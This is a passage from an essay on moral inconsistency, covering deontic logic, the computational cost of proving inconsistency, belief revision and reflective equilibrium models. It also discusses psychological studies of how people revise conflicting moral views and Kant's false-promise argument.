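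The wording of a commitment therefore matters. "Every lie is wrong" and "no act needed to save an innocent life is wrong" contradict each other about the householder's lie. But someone who believes that every lie is wrong and that every failure to save an innocent life is wrong only has to say that the householder can't avoid acting wrongly. To show that her beliefs are inconsistent, a critic must first get her to accept another principle, such as that a person always has a permissible option. The population example doesn't use agglomeration, since its last step directly contradicts the verdict on Z.

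Some formal systems rule out dilemmas from the start. One rule that Parent and Benzmüller study prevents an act from being both obligatory and forbidden in any possible situation. Without this rule, everything can become obligatory. In one of their systems, an act is obligatory if it happens in all the best worlds. If there is an endless series of better worlds, there is no best one, so every act meets this condition. This result is one reason they are suspicious of using infinite series to escape the mere addition paradox.

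They also consider a rule from the philosopher David Lewis that avoids this result. Suppose there are only two worlds, and neither is at least as good as the other. The householder tells the truth in one and protects his friend in the other. On Lewis's rule, he ought to tell the truth and ought not to, but it doesn't follow that he ought to do everything else. So a logician can allow dilemmas and still distinguish what is obligatory from what isn't.

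### How long a proof of inconsistency has to be

The rankings by total and average welfare were certificates of consistency that took little time to check. Any consistent set of commitments built from a fixed list of simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" also has a certificate that can be checked quickly. The certificate is a list of which simple statements are true and which are false. Computer scientists call this a satisfying assignment. To check it, we go through the commitments once and confirm that each comes out true.

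To prove that the commitments are inconsistent, we have to show that every assignment fails. With 50 simple statements there are 2⁵⁰ assignments, or about a million billion, so nobody could read through a record of them all. Often there is a much shorter proof, like the three-step argument about A, A+ and Z. Nobody knows whether every inconsistent set has a short proof, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the set.

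Whether every inconsistent set of commitments has a short proof of its inconsistency depends on whether NP equals coNP. A question is in NP if "yes" answers have short certificates, and in coNP if "no" answers do. "Are these commitments consistent?" is in NP. If it were also in coNP, the two classes would be the same, and most researchers think they aren't. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) explains that proving they differ requires showing that every proof system sometimes needs very long proofs. Nobody has shown this even for the standard textbook systems. Short proofs can also be hard to find when they exist, as researchers have shown for several weaker systems.

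A proof that NP and coNP differ would also settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly. In his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and he doesn't expect to see it solved in his lifetime. Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of an algebraic analogue of P versus NP in November 2026, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the original question remains open.

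There has been progress on a weaker question. Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) how OpenAI announced a method in October 2026 that, on large enough problems, tests consistency in far fewer steps than researchers had thought possible. A record of those steps would certify an inconsistency, though its length would still grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every assignment of true and false unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The method therefore doesn't help people check ordinary moral views, but they probably don't need it, since Fortnow notes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely meet a problem of this kind that existing programs can't solve.

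Principles about every possible population don't fit this pattern, because they cover infinitely many cases. In the standard logic of "every" and "some", the pattern is almost reversed. Every inconsistent set can be proved inconsistent in finitely many steps, though there is no general limit on how many. A consistent set may be true only in infinite models, which nobody can write out case by case, and no program can decide for every set whether it is consistent. Parent and Benzmüller's tools ran into this difficulty with the endless series of worlds. Even in pure logic, then, whether consistency or inconsistency is easier to certify depends on the kind of statements we are checking.

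### What an inconsistency proof establishes

If someone accepts all four statements about A, A+ and Z in exactly the sense that the proof requires, she can verify that at least one of her beliefs is false without trusting the person who found the proof. A utilitarian who ranks populations by total welfare does not accept the verdict on Z, so the proof does not require that person to revise any belief.

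The proof also limits how confident she can be in the statements. If four statements can't all be true, her confidence in them can add up to at most 300 percent. If she was 90 percent confident in each, her total was 360 percent, and she must lower it by at least 60 percentage points. She could lower her confidence in one statement by all 60 points or lower each to 75 percent.

Weakening a theorem's conditions makes each one harder to reject, but using more conditions means there are more that could be false. Arrhenius's sixth theorem relies on five conditions, transitivity and Finite Fine-Grainedness. Someone certain that exactly one of these seven assumptions is false could consistently be about 86 percent (6/7) confident in each. Before Thomas and Carlson drew attention to Finite Fine-Grainedness, the assumption about small steps, a reader would have divided her doubt among the other six.

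## Deciding which commitment to give up

The proof about populations A, A+ and Z does not show which of its four statements to give up. Some philosophers accept its principles and conclude that Z is better than A. Others are more confident that Z is not better, so they reject one of the principles.

The same thing happens with ordinary facts. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) describes a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Then the bird turns out to be black. The database's owner has to delete at least one entry, and she needs more than logic to choose which. If she deletes the claim about swans, she also has to decide whether to keep a weaker version, such as "all European swans except this one are white".

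### The smallest repairs

Suppose someone holds four commitments about the surgeon, and the facts of the story are fixed:

- **A:** Everyone must always bring about the best outcome.
- **B:** Killing one healthy person to save five brings about the best outcome.
- **C:** The surgeon may send the young man home.
- **D:** A surgeon must always save as many lives as possible.

There are two minimal inconsistent sets here, {A, B, C} and {C, D}. To restore consistency, she has to remove at least one member of each. C belongs to both, so she can drop C alone. If she keeps C, she has to drop D and also either A or B. That gives three repairs in which she removes nothing unnecessarily:

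| What she drops | What she keeps | Her view afterward |
|---|---|---|
| C | A, B and D | The surgeon must operate |
| A and D | B and C | Operating would be best, but the surgeon doesn't have to do it |
| B and D | A and C | The surgeon must do what is best, and killing the young man isn't best |

If she made as few changes as possible, she would have to drop C, even though it may be the commitment she is surest of. The number of changes also depends on how many cases she happens to have considered. Suppose she thinks about two more surgeons in other towns who face the same choice, and reaches the same verdict on each. Dropping the verdicts now means giving up three commitments, while dropping A and D still means giving up two. She would therefore keep her verdicts and drop A and D, even though she has learned nothing new about whether surgeons may kill.

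She could try to be neutral by keeping only the commitments that all three repairs keep, but there are none. Gärdenfors discusses such a rule for belief systems in general and finds that it throws away far too much.

Listing all the repairs can also become impractical. Someone with 20 separate pairs of conflicting commitments can give up either commitment in each pair, so there are 2²⁰ smallest repairs, or more than a million.

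### Ranking commitments

Theorists of belief revision usually assume that people hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Gärdenfors calls this *epistemic entrenchment*. When beliefs conflict, people give up the least entrenched.

A ranking has to place a belief at least as high as any belief that implies it. "Every lie is wrong" implies "every lie to a friend is wrong", so anyone who gives up the claim about friends has to give up the general claim too. "X and Y" also has to rank exactly as high as the lower of X and Y, because giving up either one means giving up the combination. Gärdenfors and David Makinson proved that a ranking that meets five conditions of this sort determines which beliefs to keep when we remove any given one. Gärdenfors says that applying the ranking is trivial once we have it.

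Even with a ranking, the commitments a person gives up can depend on the method she uses. Suppose our reader ranks her commitments D, C, A, B, from most to least entrenched. She could go down the list and keep each commitment that is consistent with those she has already kept. She would keep D, reject C, and keep A and B. Or she could use what Carlos Alchourrón and Makinson call *safe contraction*, which removes the lowest-ranked member of every minimal set that leads to the unwanted result. If the unwanted result is a contradiction, she removes B from {A, B, C} and C from {C, D}. She loses both, although dropping C alone would have restored consistency.

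The bigger difficulty is where the ranking comes from. Gärdenfors says that some beliefs matter more than others for planning, scientific investigation and reasoning, even if we are equally certain of them all. This importance is a good reason to protect a belief in a database, but a weaker reason to think that a moral belief is true. Slaveholders' belief that slavery was justified was central to their plans, so it would have ranked high on this measure.

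### Reflective equilibrium

Many moral philosophers prefer reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and case verdicts to each other until they fit. Nelson Goodman proposed it for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it in 1971. Kwame Anthony Appiah complained that it might only rename the problem, since it allows us to revise either the principle or the verdict. In *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, Fanselow (2011) answers that we should keep whichever belief contributes more to the overall coherence of our beliefs.

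To use this answer, we need a way to measure how well beliefs fit together. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a formal model that provides one. It starts with a fixed list of sentences and the arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They can be inconsistent, provided that she never accepts both a sentence and its own negation. Her theory is a consistent set of principles taken from the same list. The model scores her commitments and theory on three desiderata:

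- **Account:** her theory implies what she is committed to, and little else.
- **Systematicity:** her theory has few principles and many implications.
- **Faithfulness:** she still holds the commitments she started with.

Beisbart and colleagues test the model on seven sentences, which they represent by symbols. We can let the symbols stand for two principles and five verdicts. The *consent principle* is that doctors must never take any part of a person's body without consent. The *lives principle* is that doctors must always save as many lives as they can.

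| Verdict | Consent principle | Lives principle |
|---|---|---|
| Taking blood from an unwilling patient to sell it is wrong | True | No implication |
| The surgeon must not cut up the young man | True | False |
| Cutting up five unwilling people to save one is wrong | True | True |
| A doctor must take a kidney from an unwilling donor if nothing else will save a patient | False | True |
| A drug that could save either five patients or one should go to the five | No implication | True |

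In one example, the person starts with the lives principle and the first three verdicts. These are inconsistent because the lives principle implies that the surgeon must cut up the young man.

To score faithfulness, we count the initial commitments she has dropped or now denies, divide by seven, square the result and subtract the square from 1. We score account in the same way, counting each commitment that her theory contradicts or doesn't imply. An implication she hasn't accepted counts as 0.3 of a mismatch. A theory with a single principle gets 1 for systematicity. Beisbart and colleagues then take a weighted average, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The last column below shows the result of swapping the weights of account and faithfulness.

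| What she does | Account | Faithfulness | Total | Total with weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the consent principle and everything it implies | 1 | 0.980 | **0.998** | 0.993 |
| Keeps the lives principle and accepts everything it implies | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 | 0.971 |
| Adopts the consent principle as her theory, but goes on believing the lives principle too | 0.980 | 1 | 0.993 | **0.998** |

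With the original weights, she does best to reject the lives principle, which removes the contradiction. Swapping the weights makes it best to keep the principle. Beisbart and colleagues wouldn't count the second result as a reflective equilibrium, because they also require the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other, which the scoring alone doesn't guarantee.

### What the simulations found

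People usually can't compare every combination of theory and commitments, so the model also describes a process. The person picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends at a fixed point. There are finitely many combinations, and every change raises the score, so she can never return to an earlier one.

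A fixed point may not have the best possible score, because she might have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time to improve it. In 500 simulations with random starting commitments, 95 percent of the fixed points had the best possible score. In another 500 with random weights, 88 percent did. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* covers four versions of the model over a wider range of settings. All four did well at producing consistency, and none was best in general. But relatively few of their results were full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

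The method can lead someone to give up a verdict for the sake of a simpler theory, even when her verdicts are consistent. In one of the original examples, she starts with all five verdicts in the table and neither principle, and neither principle fits all five. Two outcomes, one based on each principle, tie for the best score, and a random choice determines which she reaches. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues set out step by step, she adopts the lives principle and gives up two verdicts. If we fill in the symbols as above, one of these is the verdict that the surgeon must not cut up the young man.

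Critics have more often accused reflective equilibrium of changing too little. The philosopher Richard Brandt said it seems to only reshuffle our initial prejudices. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested this by comparing 11,250 setups of the model with two crude rules. One rule finds the fewest axioms behind the initial commitments and accepts exactly what follows from them. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. With some weights, but not others, the model moved further from its starting point than the first rule and removed inconsistencies better than the second. Those weights gave a lot of importance to account and systematicity.

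So the method need not be conservative, but a person who ends up far from her prejudices hasn't necessarily moved closer to the truth. Different people can also reach different conclusions. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) reports another of Freivogel's simulation studies, in which a person who started from the same commitments each time often reached the same result, but people who started with different views rarely converged. Their final views were still compatible much more often than their initial ones. Freivogel concludes that several positions can be justified. That won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the surgeon may operate if those positions disagree about it.

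### Looking for a relevant difference

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe *moral consistency reasoning*, in which a person compares her responses to two cases and asks whether any morally relevant difference justifies treating the cases differently. This method doesn't require a theory.

Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, retells an example from the Second World War. The Norwegian resistance fighter Jan Baalsrud, pursued by the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The family began to nurse him, but the mother realized that the Nazis would murder the whole family if they found out, and she reluctantly decided to give him up. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The idea of sacrificing Marius repelled the family, and they could find no morally relevant difference between the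 two cases, so they decided to rescue Jan.

Because "Jan should be given up" and "Marius should not be given up" are about different people, they contradict each other only if we add that the cases don't differ in any relevant way, and that anyone who judges one case must judge every relevantly similar case the same way, a requirement philosophers call universalizability. The mother could have restored consistency by rejecting any of these four statements. As Campbell points out, she might have answered that, much as she loved her son, the family in Oslo should give him up too. She kept her verdict about Marius because she was surer of it, and perhaps she was surer because she loved him.

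The search for a difference can go through several rounds. Peter Singer asked why we must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit, but may buy luxuries instead of feeding a starving child far away. Someone might suggest that distance matters. If she decides on reflection that it doesn't, she might point out that she is the only person who can save the drowning child, whereas many people could feed the starving one. Singer replied by imagining other people at the pond who could save the child but do nothing. If she thinks she must still save the child, she has to find another difference or revise one of her verdicts.

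Paulo thinks Campbell and Kumar's method is largely right but too narrow. People can use it to see which pair of responses to avoid, but most moral problems don't come in pairs. It also doesn't fit the dilemma of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. The student could regard both as good without judging similar cases differently.

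Paulo's revision, *Consistency Reasoning Casuistry*, borrows from courts that follow precedent. After settling a case, we state a tentative rule that explains the decision and apply it to later cases. If the rule gives the wrong result in a new case, we can narrow it, subject to two constraints from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The new rule must be the old rule with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the original case.

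Anyone can check whether a new rule meets these constraints, but the constraints exclude very little. Suppose we condemned a lie told to a harmless person on a Monday and inferred that every lie is wrong. "Every lie is wrong unless told to a would-be murderer" meets both constraints, and so does "every lie is wrong unless told on a Tuesday". We reject the exception for Tuesdays because we think the day of the week is morally irrelevant, which is a moral judgment. Paulo accepts that the constraints alone wouldn't resolve the student's dilemma.

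### Living with an inconsistency

Sometimes the best response to a contradiction is to leave it alone for a while. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, distinguishes logic, which concerns what follows from what, from reasoning, which is how we change our beliefs. He thinks "Avoid inconsistency!" is a rule of reasoning and has exceptions. A person who discovers a contradiction may not have the time or ability to work out which belief is false, or may have to give up too many other beliefs to be sure of removing it. Harman says she should then sometimes accept the contradiction and try to keep it isolated.

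Isolating the contradiction is important because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Someone who believes both that the surgeon must operate and that he doesn't have to could derive that every lie is wrong, or that none is. She can avoid this by not using the conflicting commitments together as premises.

Harman also argues that a reasonable person should believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, since everyone makes mistakes. But then her beliefs can't all be true. If she has 100 independent beliefs, each 99 percent likely to be true, there is only about a 37 percent chance that they all are. She would still have no good reason to drop any particular one. Littlejohn (2024) similarly argues that it can be rational to believe a set of propositions we know to be inconsistent.

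People also shouldn't spend too much effort searching for contradictions. Harman (2011) points out in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that checking all our beliefs for consistency is computationally intractable, and that devoting significant resources to it isn't normally rational.

This advice works best when nothing urgent depends on the conflict. Someone who only reads about the surgeon can leave the question open for years. The surgeon himself has to either operate or send the young man home, even if he holds all four of the commitments we started with and doesn't know which to give up.

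### The repugnant conclusion as a test

Population ethics shows how people choose when every option is unattractive. For decades, many philosophers treated the Repugnant Conclusion as a reason to reject any theory that implied it. In 2021, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues challenged this practice in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*

"What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" records agreement that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive, and that the conflict among plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. The paper does not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion, and it leaves open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favor. In terms of belief revision, the paper denies that the judgment that the Repugnant Conclusion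 is false must outrank every principle, but does not specify where that judgment should rank.

The authors reached this agreement for different reasons, and some rejected arguments that others accepted. Some argue that our intuitions about huge populations are unreliable because we have trouble grasping very large numbers and seeing how many small benefits add up. We may also imagine ourselves among the people in population A, or picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Other authors doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for us to assess the Repugnant Conclusion.

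Another argument is that theories thought to avoid the conclusion have similar implications elsewhere. The average view, which ranks populations by average welfare, puts A above Z. But suppose 1,000 people have already lived slightly bad lives, at −1. Adding 10 excellent lives at 100 would raise the average to 0, while adding a million lives at 1 would raise it to about 0.998. The average view therefore favors adding the million lives barely worth living. Someone who adopted the average view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has to decide whether this result is any better.

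Zuber and colleagues write that some of them read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. They also quote a late paper in which Parfit called his own earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we can't justifiably reject strong arguments just by calling their conclusions implausible. But such an argument is strong only if its premises are plausible, and people judge principles like dominance addition partly by how they seem on reflection. It would be arbitrary to trust that impression completely and give no weight to the impression that Z is worse than A.

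When Spears (2021), one of the 29 authors, announced the statement online, some readers objected to its form. One saw it as an appeal to authority and social pressure. Another asked how anyone could know that 30 equally prominent people wouldn't sign the opposite statement. Spears replied that the article takes a substantive position and that joint statements about methods are common in other fields. The objections are fair if someone cites the number of signatures as evidence about the Repugnant Conclusion, since the authors didn't survey their field, but they don't affect the article's reasons, which readers can assess for themselves.

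Zuber and colleagues also point out that theories that differ on the Repugnant Conclusion may imply the same choices in every realistic situation. This suggests that before choosing how to repair an inconsistency, we can work out what each repair implies for the decision we face. If every repair leads to the same policy, we can adopt it without deciding which commitment is false. If the implications differ, as they do for the three repairs in the surgeon case, we have to choose a repair.

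### Whether we can check the choice

We can often check whether someone has correctly applied a rule for choosing which commitment to give up. This is quick with a ranking of four commitments, but it can take much longer in the formal model of reflective equilibrium. A person can accept a sentence, reject it or do neither, so with seven sentences there are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible sets of commitments. With 50 sentences there are about 7 × 10²³, which is too many for a computer to check one by one, so it would need a shortcut to confirm that a set is the best one.

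Choosing the rule itself is harder. The owner of the database can catch more Swedish swans to find out whether she deleted the right entry. If she did this for many errors, she could compare how often different rules picked the right entry to delete. We have no comparable record for moral commitments.

Beisbart and colleagues suggest that we could choose the weights that give their model the most plausible results. This would make the model match our judgments about good reasoning, but it would also build those judgments into the weights. Someone who is sure that the surgeon must not operate will find weights plausible if they preserve that verdict, and a committed consequentialist may prefer weights that remove it. Neither can then use the model as independent support for their view of the case.

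A critic can still catch people applying their rules inconsistently. Suppose someone keeps her verdict on the surgeon because, she says, verdicts about killing the innocent outrank any theory. She then says the sheriff may have an innocent man executed, on the grounds that utilitarianism outranks any verdict. Her two rankings conflict, so she has to give up at least one, and she would need another ranking to decide which.

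## How people respond when shown a conflict in their moral views

Logic doesn't determine whether someone who condemns the surgeon should give up her verdict or the principle it contradicts. Psychologists have studied what people do in this position.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, ran two experiments with people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle. Participants considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judged it inappropriate to maximize utility, contrary to the principle. They then revised their belief in the principle, and the revision persisted over several hours. McCloskey wanted readers of the sheriff story to respond in this way, whereas Smart kept his utilitarian principle.

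It is striking that participants revised the principle, because people often hold moral beliefs strongly and tend to favor evidence for what they already think. But the experiments tested the principle against an unusually strong verdict, one that nearly everyone shared. Someone who is certain that every lie is wrong, and has only a faint feeling that a bluff at cards is harmless, might well give up the feeling. One dilemma can't show how often people in general revise the principle rather than the verdict. Participants would also have revised the principle even if their shared verdict had been mistaken.

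Some participants may never have meant the principle to hold without exception. Lerner and Leslie think people often accept a principle because the corresponding generic, a generalization that allows exceptions, seems true. If these participants did so, they may have been correcting how they stated their view more than changing it.

The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell offer a broader account, in which people's judgments and principles shift together toward coherence. This process resembles reflective equilibrium, except that people go through it without following a method. If the account is right, a person who starts to doubt a principle may also become surer of the verdict that conflicts with it. She shouldn't count her added confidence as further evidence against the principle, because it may just be a result of her doubt.

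Horne, Rottman and Lawrence (2021) cite Holyoak and Powell's work as showing that pressure to be consistent can change beliefs about abstract principles. In *Can coherence-based interventions change dogged moral beliefs about meat-eating?*, they were unsure whether it would also change everyday beliefs that affect people's routines. For their own research, they made memes highlighting the moral similarities of pigs and dogs. Someone who accepts the similarity can become consistent by giving up pork or by deciding that there is nothing wrong with eating dogs.

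### Reconsidering similar cases

*Fallible but improvable*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, examines conflicts between two verdicts. In its main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and later rated them again. In the first round, they rated the two cases differently in 62 percent of pairs, by an average of about 1.7 points.

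The researchers divided participants into three groups for the second round. They also gave each person an inconsistency score, the sum of the gaps across all five pairs.

| How participants reconsidered the cases | Conflicting pairs that moved closer | Conflicting pairs fully resolved | Average fall in inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, on separate screens | 56 percent | 38 percent | 23 percent |
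| Both on one screen | 68 percent | 52 percent | 38 percent |
| Both on one screen, after a prompt about consistency | 66 percent | 51 percent | 48 percent |

People became more consistent when they saw the two cases together. Showing them their own first answers and asking whether these were consistent made no statistically significant further difference. Some people acknowledged an inconsistency but left it in place, while others reduced one without acknowledging it.

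Even the people who saw the cases separately became more consistent, though chance may explain part of this. If someone's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, two ratings that happened to be far apart the first time will tend to be closer the second time. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence than the overall fall in inconsistency that people respond to a conflict.

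A person's score falls by the same amount whether she becomes more critical of one act or more tolerant of the other, so it doesn't measure whether she moved in the right direction. Seeing cases together can also change people's verdicts without clearly improving them. In six studies with 719 participants in total, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that which of two acts people judge worse can depend on whether they evaluate the acts together or separately, and on how the researchers ask. When joint and separate evaluation give opposite rankings, we need some other reason to prefer one method.

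People are also better at noticing other people's conflicts than their own. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, found this in two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 participants representative of the UK population. They tested three explanations:

- People might be protecting their own views. But making them accountable for their judgments, which should reduce this kind of bias, had no effect.
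- People might put more effort into checking others. They did spend longer on it, but this explained only a fraction of the difference.
- People might have limited insight into other people's reasoning, and so be quicker to call it inconsistent. The researchers used low confidence as a sign of limited insight and found no support for this.

According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers see their findings as a reason to ask others to scrutinize our moral views. Another person may well find a conflict we have missed, but may be no better than we are at deciding which verdict to change.

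### A semester of moral philosophy

Most of these experiments gave people little time to think. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 Princeton students taking an introductory course in moral philosophy with 62 who weren't. At the start and end of the semester, the students rated controversial practices such as eating meat and withholding reparations for slavery. They also rated how far each judgment was based on intuition or emotion, and how far on deliberation or analysis.

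Across the 12 controversies the course covered, the philosophy students' views moved 0.26 points more on a seven-point scale than the other students' views. They were also more likely to switch sides. Compared with the other students, they came to rely less on intuition and more on deliberation, but only the drop in reliance on intuition predicted changes of view. Greater reliance on deliberation predicted greater confidence instead. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments can change moral views mainly by giving people reason to doubt their intuitions.

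This seems to conflict with Horne and colleagues' experiments, in which people kept an intuitive verdict and doubted a principle. But the course presented thought experiments and evidence on both sides of each controversy, and people can hold principles intuitively too. Together, the studies suggest that whether people revise a principle or a verdict depends on which one they have been given reason to distrust.

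The students had chosen their courses, so something other than the teaching could explain the difference, although the two groups didn't differ systematically in initial views or in the traits Oktar and colleagues measured. People may also misjudge how much they rely on intuition. The researchers had half of the philosophy students reflect each week on how intuition can bias judgment, but this made little detectable difference. This result counts somewhat against their explanation, though they say the exercise may have been ineffective or the study too small to detect its effect.

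### Changes that reasons don't explain

People sometimes change their moral verdicts when nobody has given them a reason to. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, asked people to judge six dilemmas, including a version of the surgeon case, three times, about a week apart.

Rehren reasoned that if people had changed their minds for good reasons, a change between the first and second rounds should usually last into the third, and people who are generally more willing to reconsider their beliefs should change more often. He concluded that the changes were hard to explain as responses to reasons. Judgments about the dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires about morality, so the instability wasn't limited to strange cases about killing one person to save five.

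*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) points out that psychologists and philosophers have paid relatively little attention to how stable moral judgments are over time. This stability matters when people's views change after they are shown a conflict, because some of those views might have changed anyway.

People can also give reasons for a moral view that they rejected minutes earlier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park filled in a survey on a clipboard, rating 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and others rated current issues.

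Two of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page back, the slip stuck to the clipboard and uncovered two statements with the opposite meaning. The participants' ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed with forbidding large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. The experimenters then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

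Participants corrected only 47 percent of the reversed statements, even counting cases where they said afterward that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had chosen the very end of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

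Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and it can have lasting effects. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that political attitudes can shift when people have false beliefs about their earlier views and make up reasons to match. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) used the same technique to change religious beliefs and attitudes.

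However, people may notice more than they admit. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes an experiment in which 64 people chose between pictures and were sometimes shown the picture they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Their pupils widened after a switch whether or not they reported it, and they often didn't report switches they had noticed. The paper suggests that people hesitate to speak up, perhaps for social reasons. Participants judged photographs and faces, so we don't know whether people who read out reversed moral statements noticed the switch and kept quiet.

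Many of Hall and colleagues' participants argued well for positions they hadn't chosen. So when someone gives up a principle and offers a good argument for doing so, we shouldn't assume the argument changed her mind. It may still be a good argument, but we have to assess that separately.

### Whether removing conflicts improves moral views

Some philosophers think people's dislike of inconsistency has helped improve societies. Kumar and Campbell, who described moral consistency reasoning, argue that when people learned more about the groups they mistreated, they noticed they were treating like cases differently and revised their views. They apply this explanation to the abolition of slavery and the decline of homophobia, among other changes.

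Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that the evidence for this is missing. They find that Kumar and Campbell rely on three papers about order effects, none of which mentions consistency reasoning, and that other psychologists have explained order effects differently. The effects are also small. In one of the papers, the order of the trolley cases shifted ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, far less than the change from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust.

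Small changes could add up if people reasoned about consistency often and the effects lasted. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that measures how often people do this in everyday life, or whether the changes typically last. The changes in Horne and colleagues' experiments lasted several hours, but a whole society's views can take decades to change.

The historical argument also has problems. Suppose 30 percent of a population learned accurate facts about a mistreated group, and 30 percent came to condemn the mistreatment. These could be entirely different people, in which case nobody reasoned from the facts to the new moral view. Even if they were the same people, they might have changed their moral views first and looked up the facts later, or adopted both under social pressure.

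Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They criticize the claim that reasoning directly changes many people's minds, but reasoning could also persuade a few people whose views then spread through laws, prestige or conformity.

*Fallible but improvable* offers more direct evidence that people adjust conflicting verdicts, but becoming consistent can make a person's views worse. Suppose someone judges one act permissible and a morally equivalent act wrong, and that one of these verdicts is correct for both acts. She has made exactly one mistake. If she now judges both acts the same way, she will have made either no mistakes or two. If *p* is the probability that she keeps the correct verdict, we can expect her to make this many mistakes on average:

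2 × (1 − *p*)

If she chooses at random, *p* is 0.5 and the average is one mistake, as before. If *p* is 0.7, the average falls to 0.6, but if *p* is 0.3, it rises to 1.4. Removing the conflict therefore improves her views on average only if she is better than chance at choosing which verdict to keep. Researchers can compare ratings to count how many conflicts people remove, but they would have to know which verdicts were correct to estimate *p*.

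## Whether consistency alone can yield moral conclusions

When two moral verdicts conflict, we rarely have an independent way to find out which is right. If a moral conclusion followed from consistency alone, we wouldn't need one, because anyone who rejected the conclusion would contradict herself, and others could confirm this by checking a proof.

Immanuel Kant, R. M. Hare and Alan Gewirth each developed an argument that seems to derive moral conclusions from consistency alone. All three arguments depend in some way on universalizability, the requirement to judge relevantly similar cases alike. If I say that you ought to repay your debts, I have to say the same about anyone in your situation, including myself.

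### Kant's false promise

In Kant's ethics, a maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "when I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan". Under his Formula of Universal Law, we may act only on maxims that we can at the same time will as universal laws. This requires more than judging similar cases alike, because we have to imagine a world in which everyone acts on the maxim and ask whether we could will that world while acting on the maxim ourselves.

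Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, explains how the false promise fails this test:

1. A man wills to get money by making a false promise.
2. He also wills that everyone who needs money does the same.
3. In that world nobody would believe a promise to repay, so nobody would lend money on the strength of one.
4. He therefore wills to get money by a false promise, and also wills a world in which false promises don't get anyone money.

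Korsgaard calls this a practical contradiction, because the maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone adopted it. She prefers this reading of Kant to two others. On the logical reading, the man can't make his false promise because promising would no longer exist. On the teleological reading, his maxim conflicts with a natural purpose, such as the role of promises in creating trust. But a liar might not care about that purpose.

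Hegel objected that a world without property contains no contradiction, and that theft leads to one only if we assume that property should exist. One could say the same about promises. Korsgaard answers that the man making a false promise needs promises to exist, since he plans to use one. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, thinks the conflict is between willing the maxim as one's own and willing it as a law for everyone. She compares it to willing that I eat chocolate and also that nobody does.

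These replies explain how a contradiction can arise without assuming that promises are valuable. But the man wills (2) only because he is applying Kant's test. An ordinary liar wants other people to keep telling the truth, and he can want that without inconsistency. Korsgaard stresses that Kant doesn't claim that immoral conduct is itself contradictory. Kant gives his reason for accepting the test later, when he argues that a fully rational person would follow it. Someone who rejects that argument can make a false promise without contradicting himself.

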